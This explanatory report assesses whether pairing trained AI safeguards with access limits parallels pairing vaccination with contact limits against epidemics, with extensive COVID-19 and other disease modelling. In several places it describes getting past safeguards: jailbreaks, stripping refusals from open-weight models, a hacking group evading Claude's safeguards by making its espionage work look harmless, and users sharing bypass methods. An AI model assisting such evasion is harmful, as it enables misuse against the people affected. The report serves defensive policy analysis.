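# Vaccination plus contact limits as a model for combining trained safeguards with access limits against AI misuse

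## The comparison and the argument it makes

Some epidemics shrink only when vaccination is combined with reduced contact between people. The comparison applies this finding to the misuse of AI. Safeguards that developers train into a model correspond to vaccination, and rules on who may use the model, and how, correspond to reduced contact.

This report uses two terms from epidemiology throughout. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects, and an epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. Contact limits are measures that reduce transmission without medicine, such as distancing, isolation and closures. Epidemiologists call them non-pharmaceutical interventions. The AI vocabulary needs more explanation because it is newer and organisations divide it up differently.

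### Misuse and the safeguards against it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. For example, someone might use an image generator to make a sexual picture of a person without their consent. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the policy research group GovAI, describes misuse as a chain of events with several points where someone can intervene. The developer can keep the model from producing the picture, a social media platform can detect it and block people from sharing it, and the developer can afterwards revoke the user's access. Much of the literature on safeguards concerns a more serious case, in which a person asks a model for help making a biological weapon.

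A trained safeguard is a protection that developers build into a model during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, describes such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters". The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how a model turns a request into an answer. In refusal training, a common example, developers show the model many requests for, say, bomb-making instructions, together with the refusals they want, and adjust the weights until it declines such requests by itself. The knowledge stays in the model, though, and a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around the refusal) can bring it out. Developers can also remove dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, from the training data so that the model learns less of it.

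An access limit is a deployment rule on who may use a model, for what and how much. For example, a developer might check a customer's identity and employer before giving them access to a model's more dangerous biological abilities. Usage caps and account bans are access limits too. Shevlane (2022) gave an early statement of the idea in *Structured Access*. The developer keeps possession of the system, lets people interact with it at arm's length, and must also stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a scale of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chatbot applications and requests sent by code, to models that anyone can download.

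A filter is a separate classifier that checks requests or answers while the model is in use. Examples include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A filter does not change the main model's weights, so it is not a trained safeguard. It is also not an access limit, because it checks text rather than restricting who can use the model or how much they can use it.

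The downloadable models at the far end of the scale, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are open-weight, meaning anyone can obtain their parameters, run them and modify them outside the developer's control. The developer cannot ban a user or recall the copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that a determined user can switch off external monitoring and filters, then retrain the model until its safety behaviour is gone. Of the protections discussed so far, only the trained ones remain in a downloaded copy, and only as long as they withstand tampering. This matters more because advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the rest, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

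### Where filters fall

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts safeguards by where they act. Model-level safeguards change the model's parameters. System-level safeguards, which include filters, monitor or restrict the model's inputs and outputs without changing its parameters. Societal-level safeguards lie outside the model and its deployment, as when a company that sells synthetic DNA screens its orders for dangerous sequences.

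The Forum also sorts safeguards by function, with access control as a separate category that is not assigned to a level. Access control fits awkwardly at the system level anyway, because the definition of that level covers inputs and outputs, while an identity check restricts a person.

| Safeguard | Example | Function | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained safeguard | Model trained to refuse weapons requests | Behavioural alignment | Model |
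| Trained safeguard | Pathogen-engineering protocols left out of training data | Capability limitation | Model |
| Filter | Classifier that screens answers for dangerous procedures | Detection and intervention | System |
| Access limit | Identity check before use of certain capabilities | Access control | None stated |
| Measure outside AI | Screening of DNA orders | Ecosystem mitigation | Societal |

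In the comparison with epidemics, vaccination stands for what developers do in training. This could cause confusion, because real vaccines can also be a safeguard against AI misuse. RAND, an American research organisation, published nine measures against AI-enabled bioweapons in August 2026. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND's researchers treat public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. A vaccine stockpile would be a societal-level safeguard of this kind.

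The comparison pairs trained safeguards with access limits, and filters are neither. This is a practical difficulty because companies that keep their weights private often combine training, content classifiers and enforcement of their usage policies, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Anyone who tests the finished product tests all of these at once. For instance, *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) mentions that Meta announced a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests for its Muse Spark model. Nobody can tell from the percentage alone whether training or a filter produced the refusals, and if a filter did, the result isn't evidence for either trained safeguards or access limits.

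The epidemic comparison divides safeguards into training and access limits, but other divisions are possible. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) separates safeguards that gate a capability from those that shape it. Refusal training and authenticated access both gate a capability, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge and the safeguard restricts who can get it or when. Removing training data shapes the capability. On this view, refusal training has more in common with an identity check than with data removal.

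### Defence in depth and the vaccine illustration

Defence in depth means using several imperfect protections so that one can stop what another misses. An AI developer can do this by training a model for safety and filtering both the requests it receives and the answers it gives. Safety engineers often compare the protections to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

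The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses infectious disease to illustrate defence in depth. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing can together substantially reduce the risk of infection, although "none of these methods are 100% effective on their own". The experts recommend the approach for AI but caution that it is unlikely to be sufficient by itself. Their AI examples in that passage are controls on training data and on laboratory equipment and reagents, so they do not combine trained safeguards with limits on users.

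The claim in their illustration is also weaker than the one in the comparison. It is that several partial measures reduce risk more than one does, which is true of many things. The epidemic finding involves a threshold. If R is 3 and each of two measures independently halves it, either one alone leaves R at 1.5 and the disease still spreads, but both together reduce it to 0.75 and the epidemic dies out. A modest second measure can therefore turn growth into decline. The general case for defence in depth doesn't establish whether AI misuse has such a threshold.

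Layers also have to fail separately to help much. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem for AI safety techniques in general, and the Frontier Model Forum asks for guardrails with "uncorrelated failure modes". A thief who copied a model's weights would escape every access limit and could also train away the refusals, so one breach could defeat both layers.

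The exact comparison of vaccination plus contact limits to trained safeguards plus access limits has no identifiable author, but parts of it appear in separate papers. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) applies the vaccine metaphor only to training. Developers expose a model to small doses of fact-checked falsehoods, each paired with its correction, so that it learns to reject them. The method also includes a quarantine, but this separates the false claims from the model's other training data and does not involve users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) combines restrictions trained into the model with checks on who the user is, but does not refer to epidemics.

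### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the comparison makes the following argument.

1. In at least some epidemics, control needs both vaccination and contact limits.
2. The parts of an epidemic correspond to parts of AI misuse.
3. Trained safeguards are inadequate alone, and so are access limits.
4. The two layers together achieve what neither does alone.
5. The adversary's response does not undo the gain.

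The conclusion is that trained safeguards and access limits, used together, can hold AI misuse to a level that neither could reach.

Premise 1 is a matter for epidemiologists, and it can be true without implying anything about computers. Premise 2 connects the two subjects. It requires the paired items to behave alike in the respects that make the combined measures work. A list of pairs is not enough to establish this, since almost anything can be paired with something else if only the names have to match.

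Premise 3 depends on what counts as adequate. Epidemic control has a standard in the threshold at R = 1, but misuse has no agreed equivalent, and a safeguard that stops a curious teenager may do nothing against a government laboratory. Even so, an example in the essay *AI safety is not a model property* gives a general reason to doubt that training could ever be enough. A propagandist asks a model only for accurate summaries of news stories and adds the misleading context separately. No single request is objectionable, so a model that refused every request for false information would still help the propagandist.

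The comparison is meant to support premise 4, which could be true in more than one way. The layers might act independently, each removing a share of the misuse that the other lets through. Or one layer might keep the other working. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points to the second possibility. It ranks access control as the most consequential layer for biological AI models because access control determines whether downstream safeguards can be enforced at all. For example, a company that keeps its model's weights private also keeps users from retraining the model to remove its refusals. That would be a real benefit of combining the layers, but the mechanism differs from that of vaccination and contact limits, which each cut transmission.

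The comparison is weakest at premise 5. Pathogens change through blind variation and selection, whereas a person who misuses AI can be an adaptive adversary, someone who observes the defences and changes method, target or tool in response. One such response is substitution, the move from a guarded system to a less guarded one, which is easier because open-weight models lag only a short time behind the leading models.

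Premises 3, 4 and 5 are claims about AI. If evidence about AI established all three, the conclusion would follow without the comparison to an epidemic. Whether the comparison would still be useful, and how, depends on what analogies can do besides prove a conclusion.

### What an analogy can establish

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general form of an argument from analogy. If two systems, a source and a target, are alike in some known ways and the source has a further feature, then the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one. Here the source is epidemic control, the target is AI misuse, and the further feature is that two partial measures work together where each fails alone. Philosophers call the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy.

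In such arguments, "plausibly" often means only that an idea deserves investigation and has not yet been rigorously tested or proved. Benjamin Franklin reasoned this way in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour and crooked path, noted that points attract the fluid, and asked whether they might also attract lightning. His next sentence, "Let the experiment be made," shows that he did not think the list settled the question.

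A long list of similarities can also be worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, share the same logical properties. If swans of the same colour gather in groups, that is no reason to think congruent line segments do. Mary Hesse, whose work on scientific analogy dates from the 1960s, therefore required a causal connection between the shared features and the inferred feature. By that standard, loose resemblances between disease control and preventing AI misuse, such as the term computer "virus" or the imperfect tools of defenders in both fields, hardly matter. The relevant similarity would be that trained safeguards and access limits reduce the same quantity at different steps, as vaccination and contact limits both reduce R.

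Even a causal analogy can mislead. John Norton gives an example in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones much as a fluid flows, and physicists who pursued the likeness concluded that heat was a substance that could not be created or destroyed. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Joule and others had shown that heat and work convert into each other. In Norton's view, no formal rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and an inference is good only to the extent that some fact warrants it.

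The forum post *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* compares the two fields and finds the differences more compelling than the similarities. That may well be right about biological and AI risk in general, but the argument here concerns one mechanism, and a difference counts against it only if it disturbs that mechanism. One difference that does is that AI misuse involves an adversary who plans. Epidemiology can suggest looking for two partial barriers whose joint effect holds up after people have adjusted to them, but only evidence about AI systems and the people who misuse them can prove that the mechanism is present.

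## When an epidemic needs both vaccination and fewer contacts

A short formula shows when an epidemic needs both vaccination and contact limits, as premise 1 says some do. In a population with no immunity and no measures, one infected person infects R0 others on average. If everyone cuts their contacts by a fraction c, that person meets fewer people and infects only R0(1 − c) of them. Now suppose that a share v of the population has had a vaccine, and that the vaccine prevents a share e of the infections these people would otherwise catch. Epidemiologists call v the coverage and e the efficacy. The vaccine then saves a randomly chosen contact from infection with probability ev, which leaves

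R = R0(1 − c)(1 − ev)

The terms multiply because contact limits reduce the number of meetings, while the vaccine reduces the chance that a meeting passes on the infection.

### Three regimes

Suppose the vaccine prevents 85% of infections, 70% of people are vaccinated, and limits cut contacts by 30%. Vaccination then multiplies R0 by 0.405, and the limits multiply it by 0.7. The results for three diseases with different R0 values are as follows.

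| R0 | R with vaccination alone | R with contact limits alone | R with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 2.10 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 2.43 | 4.20 | 1.70 |

With these values, either measure alone is enough to shrink the epidemic when R0 is at most about 1.4. Between 1.4 and about 2.5, vaccination is enough without contact limits. Between about 2.5 and 3.5, the epidemic shrinks only under both measures, and above that range it grows even with both.

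These boundaries depend on how strong the measures are. At an R0 of 3, raising coverage from 70% to 79% would make the contact limits unnecessary. Cutting contacts by more than two thirds would make the vaccine unnecessary, and Portugal made a cut of about that size in spring 2020, before any vaccine existed. Viana, van Dorp and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the pandemic during the SARS-CoV-2 vaccination rollout*, estimated that the average person there went from 12.6 relevant contacts a day to 4.2, and that R fell from 2.20 to 0.69. The formula gives 0.73 for the same cut, but this is not an independent test of it, since the contact numbers and R values come from one fitted model. So saying that an epidemic needs both measures usually means that people would not accept either one for long at the strength it would need to work alone.

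With no contact limits, the formula gives R = 1 when coverage is (1 − 1/R0)/e. Fine, Eames and Heymann point out in *Herd Immunity* that if the efficacy e is below 1 − 1/R0, vaccinating the whole population would still not eliminate the infection. At an R0 of 3, this is true of any vaccine with an efficacy below 67%. In such cases, raising coverage could not replace contact limits.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that the vaccine is distributed at random, and that everybody cuts their contacts by the same fraction. It also ignores immunity from past infection and the fading of protection over time. In real populations, the coverage needed can be lower or higher than the formula gives. Fine and colleagues imagine a population in which each high-risk case infects five other high-risk people and each low-risk case infects one low-risk person. R0 is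 5, so the simple rule gives a target of 80% coverage for the whole population, but vaccinating 80% of the high-risk group alone would prevent outbreaks. However, people who refuse vaccination often live near each other or belong to the same community, and an infection can spread among them even where average coverage is high.

*Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) cites a simple model in which the share of people who must be immune falls to 43%, almost a third less than in a uniform population, once differences in age and social activity are included. This works only if the most connected people become immune early. That tends to happen in an epidemic because they are infected first, but a vaccination programme has to identify them.

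Multiplying the two terms also assumes that vaccination does not change how many contacts people have. If vaccinated people start seeing more friends, c falls as v rises, and the formula overstates the measures' combined effect.

### A full adult programme in the UK

COVID-19 is the best-documented case in which vaccination alone looked insufficient. In *Vaccination and non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2021) modelled what would happen if the UK dropped its contact limits after offering two doses to every adult. They divided the population by age and region and fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital admissions, intensive care and test results. By default, they assumed that 95% of people over 80, 85% of those aged 50 to 79 and 75% of younger adults would take the vaccine, and that nobody under 18 would get it.

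At the time, researchers knew much more about how well the vaccines prevented illness than about how well they prevented infection, and only protection against infection enters the formula. Moore and colleagues therefore tried four values for this protection, from 0% to 85%. At 0%, R without contact limits stayed at 3.15 however many doses people received. (R0 was higher, at about 4.3, but some people were already immune from earlier infection.) At 85%, R without contact limits fell to 1.58 by the end of the programme (credible interval about 1.4 to 1.8), so the epidemic would still have grown even in the best case they considered for the vaccine.

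The simple formula comes fairly close to this. The programme would have reached about 65% of the whole population, which gives 3.15 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.65), or 1.41. The more detailed model probably gives a higher value because many of the unvaccinated were children, who mix a great deal with each other.

Moore and colleagues also projected deaths if the UK kept strict limits until January 2022 and then removed them all at once. Over the following two years, 21,400 people would die if the vaccine prevented 85% of infections and 96,700 if it prevented 60%. The uncertainty interval around the lower figure ran from under 1,500 to more than 55,000. Slightly higher uptake, with 90% of people aged 50 to 79 and 85% of younger adults vaccinated, would reduce the lower projection to about 1,000 deaths.

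The model left out new variants and waning immunity, either of which would have made vaccination alone look worse. But its death projections may be too high, because they assume no response to a growing wave. Moore and colleagues expected governments and the public to react if hospitals filled up, so they described their scenarios as pessimistic. The estimate of R does not depend on that assumption, which makes it the better evidence for premise 1.

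### The race between vaccination and infection

The formula assumes that vaccination coverage is already in place. If a country starts vaccinating during an outbreak, the virus may spread widely before coverage is high enough, even if the finished programme would have been adequate.

In *Despite vaccination, China needs non-pharmaceutical interventions to prevent widespread outbreaks of COVID-19*, Yang, Marziano and colleagues (2021) simulated an outbreak in China, where almost nobody had yet caught the virus. The outbreak began with 40 imported infections, and vaccination started 15 days later at 6 million doses a day. The vaccine was 80% effective at preventing infection, and coverage could not exceed 70%. Without contact limits, R began at 2.5.

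With neither vaccination nor contact limits, the model projected 9.4 million deaths over two years. Vaccination alone cut this by only 6.7%. R fell below 1 after 69 days, but mainly because so many people had already caught the virus. By then 52.2% of the population had been infected, and only about one person in fifteen had been vaccinated.

Even at 30 million doses a day, five times the baseline rate, more than 7.7 million people died because vaccination still took too long. Giving two doses to 70% of 1.44 billion people requires about 2 billion doses. That takes 11 months at 6 million a day and more than two months at 30 million a day, roughly as long as the uncontrolled epidemic took to peak.

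Contact limits help because they slow the virus without slowing vaccination. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley et al., 2004) gives a rough rule for the time an early outbreak takes to double: 0.69 times the average interval between one infection and the next, divided by R0 − 1. The same reasoning applies when limits have already lowered R. With an illustrative interval of five days, cases double every 2.3 days at an R of 2.5 and every 11.6 days at an R of 1.3. Forty cases need about 24 doublings to reach half of China's population, which takes eight weeks at an R of 2.5 and nine months at an R of 1.3. Real growth slows as people become immune, so these are not predictions, but they show how much time a country can gain from limits that never bring R below 1.

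In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, contact limits that held R at 1.3 and vaccination at the baseline rate together reduced deaths to 76,700 and cut the overall burden of disease by about 99%. The vaccine accounted for about 40 percentage points of that cut. R fell below 1 after about nine months, when half of the population had been vaccinated and fewer than 1% had caught the virus. Under the simple formula, 29% coverage would have been enough. One reason more was needed is that the programme began with older people and those with underlying conditions, while younger people had the most contacts.

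The number of deaths depended heavily on how strict the limits were and when they were eased. Nearly 2 million people died despite vaccination if the limits held R at 1.5, but fewer than 50 died if they held it at 1.1. Easing the limits nine months after vaccination began, letting R rise from 1.3 to 1.5, raised deaths from 76,700 to 173,000. Doing the same after a full year raised them only to 81,700. Yang and colleagues therefore concluded that strict limits had to last at least a year, which is about how long China would take to vaccinate 70% of its population at the rate it was going.

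Viana and colleagues modelled the same race between infection and vaccination in Portugal, where about a fifth of people had antibodies from infection by January 2021. If the country had returned to normal contacts in April 2021, R would have dropped below 1 in mid-May, with 60% of the population protected by infection and only 10% by vaccination. The model projected about 58,000 hospital admissions by the end of the year in that case, compared with about 1,450 if contacts had risen only to their summer 2020 level.

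These results come from models and depend on each model's assumptions about vaccines and behaviour. But they agree on the mechanism for three countries with different histories of infection.

### When England and China lifted their limits

England removed its legal limits on social contact on 19 July 2021, when 68.2% of adults had had two doses. By then the Delta variant, which was not in the early projections, had displaced Alpha. Sonabend, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England*, estimated that Delta was 76% more transmissible than Alpha. In the weeks before 19 July, vaccination and the remaining limits together kept R below 1 for Alpha but not for Delta, because Delta raised R0 in the formula and lowered the vaccine's efficacy.

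The government had planned to lift the limits on 21 June but postponed this by four weeks because of Delta. In Sonabend and colleagues' central scenario, the delay reduced the peak in daily hospital admissions from 3,900 to 1,400. *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* reports separate modelling from June 2021, in which a month's delay also made the Delta wave much smaller but did not prevent it.

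The epidemic then grew less than the threshold alone might suggest. Daily cases peaked at 56,282 on 15 July, four days before the limits ended, so lifting them cannot explain why cases began to fall. Cases halved within two weeks of the peak, then began to rise slowly again in August. Sonabend and colleagues think the July peak probably came from extra mixing during the European football championship, especially among young men.

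People also remained more careful than the law required. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022), who also produced the UK estimates above, reviewed the projections they had prepared for the government during 2021. Hospital admissions up to September mostly fell within the projected ranges, but partly because errors had offset each other. The early projections did not include Delta, which pushed them down, but they also assumed that people would return to normal contacts more quickly than they did, which pushed them up. The February projections also overestimated deaths, perhaps because treatment had improved.

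Voluntary contact limits can outlast legal ones, as they did in England after July 2021, so a model that equates c with the law will get the timing wrong. England was therefore not a clean test of vaccination without contact limits. It also did not test the projection of 21,400 deaths, which assumed that strict limits would stay in place for another six months and then end overnight.

China kept its strict limits much longer than the year Yang and colleagues had called for, and lifted most of them in December 2022. By then about 90% of people had received two doses, well above the 70% ceiling in the simulation. The Omicron variant still infected most of the population within weeks. The official count of deaths in hospital was in the tens of thousands, while outside estimates reached a million or more.

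High coverage failed to prevent the wave because the vaccine no longer prevented enough infections. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues note in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* that Omicron was very good at evading antibodies from vaccination or earlier infection, so countries needed booster doses. Suppose protection against infection had fallen to 30%. Then 90% coverage would have left R at about 1.8, even at the old R0 of 2.5.

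An earlier Chinese projection was more optimistic about ending the limits, but its standard of safety was low. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination as an alternative to non-drug interventions to prevent local resurgence*, calculated that a city could fully relax its limits at 50.4% coverage if the vaccine was 79.3% effective. Their criterion was that a resurgence be no more likely than under the strictest limits without a vaccine, when its probability was 51%. Even their most relaxed setting assumed that infected people went into isolation after ten days on average. The result therefore does not contradict the case for combining vaccination with contact limits.

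Whether either country had COVID-19 under control when it lifted its limits depends on what "control" means. Thompson and colleagues list several possible aims, including local elimination of the pathogen, holding R below 1, and keeping severe cases to a manageable number. In England, vaccination did not hold R below 1 for Delta, but it made severe illness much less likely, so it came closer to keeping severe cases manageable. Premise 1 is easiest to defend if control means shrinking the epidemic. If control means keeping harm tolerable, vaccination may be enough even if it cannot stop the epidemic.

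### Epidemics that one measure could control

SARS, a disease caused by a relative of the COVID-19 virus, killed about 800 people before health authorities contained it, and they did so without a vaccine. Their main tools were isolating people with symptoms and quarantining those they had met. Fraser and colleagues worked out when such measures suffice. Suppose isolation begins as soon as symptoms appear and prevents a share q of the infections a person would cause from then on. If a share s of all transmission happens before symptoms, or from people who never have any, then isolation reduces R0 to

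R = R0(1 − q + qs)

With perfect isolation, q is 1 and R is R0 times s. Isolation alone can then stop an outbreak only if s is below 1/R0, meaning each person infects fewer than one other before showing symptoms.

SARS met this condition comfortably. R0 in Hong Kong was between 2 and 4, and Fraser and colleagues put s at no more than 11%. Even with the highest of these values, isolation that is 90% effective brings R down to 0.8. But isolation that is only 75% effective leaves R at 1.3, so the outbreak could still grow if isolation was sloppy or late. Patients in Hong Kong often reached hospital two or more days after falling ill, although the delays shortened as the outbreak went on.

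The same calculation shows why this approach does not work for every disease. For pandemic influenza, between 30% and 50% of transmission happens before symptoms appear, and for HIV the share is above 80%. Fraser and colleagues concluded that isolation and tracing would have done little against the early spread of HIV and would struggle against influenza. According to Thompson and colleagues, COVID-19 also spreads substantially from people without symptoms, which is a key reason it is still circulating and SARS is not. When nobody can tell who is infectious, contact limits have to apply to everyone, which makes them far more burdensome. Widespread testing can help by finding some of the infected people who have no symptoms.

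Measles control depends almost entirely on vaccination. The disease spreads so easily that ordinary contact limits cannot stop it alone. At an R0 of 15, people would have to give up more than 93% of their contacts. But the vaccine is very effective. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* calculates that, at 95% effectiveness, two-dose coverage of 88% is enough if R0 is 6, whereas an R0 of 19 requires almost 100%.

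Vaccination alone can therefore control measles in many populations, but with little room for error. Above an R0 of 20, even universal coverage with this vaccine would fail. Fine and colleagues describe how measles vaccination coverage fell in several countries after the disease had become rare and media scares made the vaccine seem more dangerous than the disease. A vaccination programme that works well removes the visible reason to take part in it, which is one way a measure that was sufficient alone can become insufficient.

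Health workers in some places held smallpox back mainly by finding cases and quarantining their contacts. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* mentions the "Leicester method", which combined this with special smallpox hospitals. According to Fraser and colleagues, isolation alone would not reliably stop smallpox even if it were 90% effective, because R0 is between 4 and 10 and up to 20% of transmission can happen before the rash appears. Adding thorough contact tracing would stop it, even at the highest plausible R0.

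Smallpox eradication relied on vaccination, but not on reaching a single coverage target everywhere. Fine and colleagues explain that routine vaccination was enough in some populations. Elsewhere, health workers followed it with campaigns in high-risk areas to break the last chains of transmission. Smallpox therefore does not fit neatly into any of the three regimes. Tracing could contain an outbreak in a town with good public health services, but eradicating the disease worldwide took vaccines and knowledge of where the remaining cases were.

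Premise 1 is only that some epidemics need both measures, so SARS, measles and smallpox do not refute it. They do rule out the stronger claim that two partial defences are always more likely to succeed than one good one. For measles, a health service would usually do better to spend its next pound on vaccinating more people than on reducing contacts.

### Contact limits as a temporary bridge

In most plans for COVID-19, contact limits were meant to hold infections down only until vaccination could take over. Thompson and colleagues describe highly restrictive limits as a reasonable short-term measure when the long-term strategy is to develop and deploy an effective vaccine. Vaccination was preferred for the long term because closures and distancing disrupt work and schooling for as long as they last, whereas a vaccinated person needs at most an occasional booster.

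Contact limits work as a bridge only if something later makes them unnecessary, and the projections for the UK and China differ on how far finishing vaccination would do this. In the Chinese simulation, limits were necessary mainly because vaccination was unfinished. Most of the danger came from lifting them early, and it shrank as coverage grew. In the UK model, R was still 1.58 after every adult had been offered two doses, and waiting longer with the same vaccine and uptake would not have changed it. To return to normal contacts without another wave, the UK needed something more, such as higher uptake, vaccination of children, a better vaccine or further immunity from infection. Access limits on AI would need an end point of their own to work as a bridge.

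A country that cannot reach R below 1 by vaccination can still reduce the damage by lifting its contact limits slowly. Moore and colleagues modelled several ways of lifting limits, with a vaccine that prevented 85% of infections. After a sudden partial easing in February 2021, deaths peaked at 1,670 a day. When all limits were removed gradually over five months, the peak was 430 a day, and over ten months it was 46. Lifting limits more slowly leaves more time for vaccination and lets a government stop if infections or deaths rise too fast.

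A government can't take too long to vaccinate, because contact limits weaken even when nobody repeals them. Keeling and colleagues used the course of the epidemic to infer how cautious people in England were from April 2020 to the end of 2021. Caution rose with each lockdown, then declined gradually between lockdowns as people tried to get back to normal life. It also rose and fell with events unrelated to the rules, such as news about Delta and the football championship. A plan that relies on a 30% cut in contacts for a year may therefore get 30% in the first months and much less by the end, when the last and hardest-to-reach people are still unvaccinated.

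## What plays the part of host, pathogen and contact in AI misuse

For premise 2 to hold, something in AI misuse must reproduce as an infection does. Otherwise a reproduction number has nothing to measure.

There are at least three ways to assign the parts.

| Part | Model as host | Society as host | AI agents as hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | A harmful request | An act of misuse | A harmful instruction or habit |
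| Infection | The model complies | Someone suffers harm | An agent adopts it |
| Contact | A user sends a request | A misuser reaches a victim | One agent reads what another wrote |
| Vaccination | Trained safeguards | Protections outside the model | Resistance in the receiving agent |
| Contact limits | Access limits | Access limits | Limits on which agents can communicate |

AI agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser and often exchanging messages with other agents.

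### The model as host

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used its model Claude for cyber espionage. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the group got past Claude's safeguards by making the work look harmless.

If Claude is the host, each of the group's requests is an exposure. Refusal training resembles a vaccine because it lowers the chance that a request succeeds. Access limits resemble contact limits because they lower the number of requests that arrive. Suppose A harmful requests would arrive without any limits, access limits stop a share a of them, and trained safeguards stop a share s of the rest. The number that succeed is

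H = A(1 − a)(1 − s)

The number of misuse requests that succeed can be calculated in the same way as R, by multiplying the starting number by the share that gets past each measure. If access limits stop 30% of 1,000 requests and safeguards stop 60% of the rest, 280 succeed.

However, H is a number of cases, while R is the factor by which cases multiply from one round of infection to the next. A 30% cut in H means 30% fewer successful requests, but a 30% cut in R can reduce cases by much more than 30%. An epidemic with 100 new cases and an R of 1.2 has about 620 new cases ten rounds later, but if contact limits bring R down to 0.84, it has about 17. H has no threshold like R = 1, below which an epidemic shrinks. It falls in proportion to what each layer stops, and it reaches zero only if one layer is perfect.

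H behaves differently because one successful request does not cause the next. When Claude complied with the hackers, its weights stayed the same, and other users' conversations began as they would have otherwise. The hackers could reuse whatever had worked, but they had to bring it into each new conversation themselves.

The mapping also lacks a varied population of hosts. People's immune systems differ, so an infection that one vaccinated person catches may not affect the next. But everyone who uses a particular hosted model talks to a copy with the same weights, so a request that gets past the safeguards for one user will probably do so for others. If the model refuses 95% of test requests, every copy is probably vulnerable to the other 5%, and a persistent user can look for more requests like them.

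Identical copies also have an advantage, because the developer can correct a flaw in every hosted copy at once, whereas a vaccination programme takes months to reach a whole country. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model do not get the correction.

AI misuse also has no equivalent of herd immunity. When most people are immune to a disease, it rarely reaches the rest, so vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated neighbours. A model that refuses harmful requests does not protect people from the misuse of other models. If nine out of ten models refused every such request, the tenth would still answer as many as before, and possibly more as misusers moved to it.

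### Society as host

If society is the host, then in the earlier example of a sexual picture made without consent, the infection is the harm to the person shown. That person does not become more likely to make such pictures of other people, so the infection does not spread from them. News of the case might encourage imitators, but each would need their own access to a model and their own way past its safeguards.

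Some acts of misuse do start something that reproduces. People may forward the picture. A hacker may release a computer worm, and someone who used a model to help make a biological weapon could start an actual epidemic. Trained safeguards and access limits work before any of this happens, so they affect how many outbreaks start. How fast an outbreak grows depends on other measures, such as social media moderation or public health services.

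The mapping also misplaces vaccination. A vaccine changes the host, whereas a trained safeguard changes the model, which is part of the source of infection here. Training a model to refuse is therefore more like cleaning the water supply. The counterpart of a vaccine would be a measure that makes society harder to harm, such as screening DNA orders.

For human misuse, tetanus is a closer medical parallel than COVID-19. People catch tetanus when bacteria from soil or dust enter a wound, not from each other. Vaccination and wound care each prevent some cases, and together they prevent more. But vaccinating one person does not protect anyone else, and there is no threshold below which the disease dies out. Combining trained safeguards with access limits could likewise prevent more misuse than either would alone. R would be the wrong measure of their success, and how hard they are to evade might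 be a better one.

### Bypass methods that users share

When people misuse AI, the closest thing to transmission is sharing ways around safeguards. One person finds a method and tells others, who use it and tell more people. The hosts here are the people who want to misuse a model, the pathogen is the method, and contact happens wherever these people talk to each other.

This restores a kind of reproduction number, R. Suppose each person who has a working method passes it to m new users a day, and the method works for d days before the developer blocks it. Early on, R is roughly m × d. If m is 0.5, R is 3.5 when blocking takes a week and 0.5 when it takes a day. The developer has to block the method before it spreads widely, much as a vaccination programme has to reach people before an infection does.

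The parallel is limited because holding R below 1 is not enough if a single user can do serious harm. R is also an average, which can mislead when one public post can reach thousands of people at once. Most people would rather not catch COVID-19, but the hosts in AI misuse want a way past the safeguard and may search for one.

The defences fit the analogy even less well. Blocking the method in a hosted model doesn't make any of these people immune to the next one. Banning an account stops its owner from using the method there, but not from passing it on, because people share methods elsewhere. Forum moderators could reduce that contact, but forum moderation is not an access limit on the model. So the analogy regains transmission when people share methods, but trained safeguards and access limits still don't act as vaccination and contact limits.

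### A dispute about the analogy with biology

David Manheim's forum post *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues more broadly against comparing AI risk to biological risk. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which researchers understand increasingly well, while AI could do harm through computer networks, infrastructure, politics and the economy. Health authorities also have well-explored ways to limit pandemics, and rules for reporting disease and handling pathogens, but Manheim considered the equivalents for AI largely theoretical or missing.

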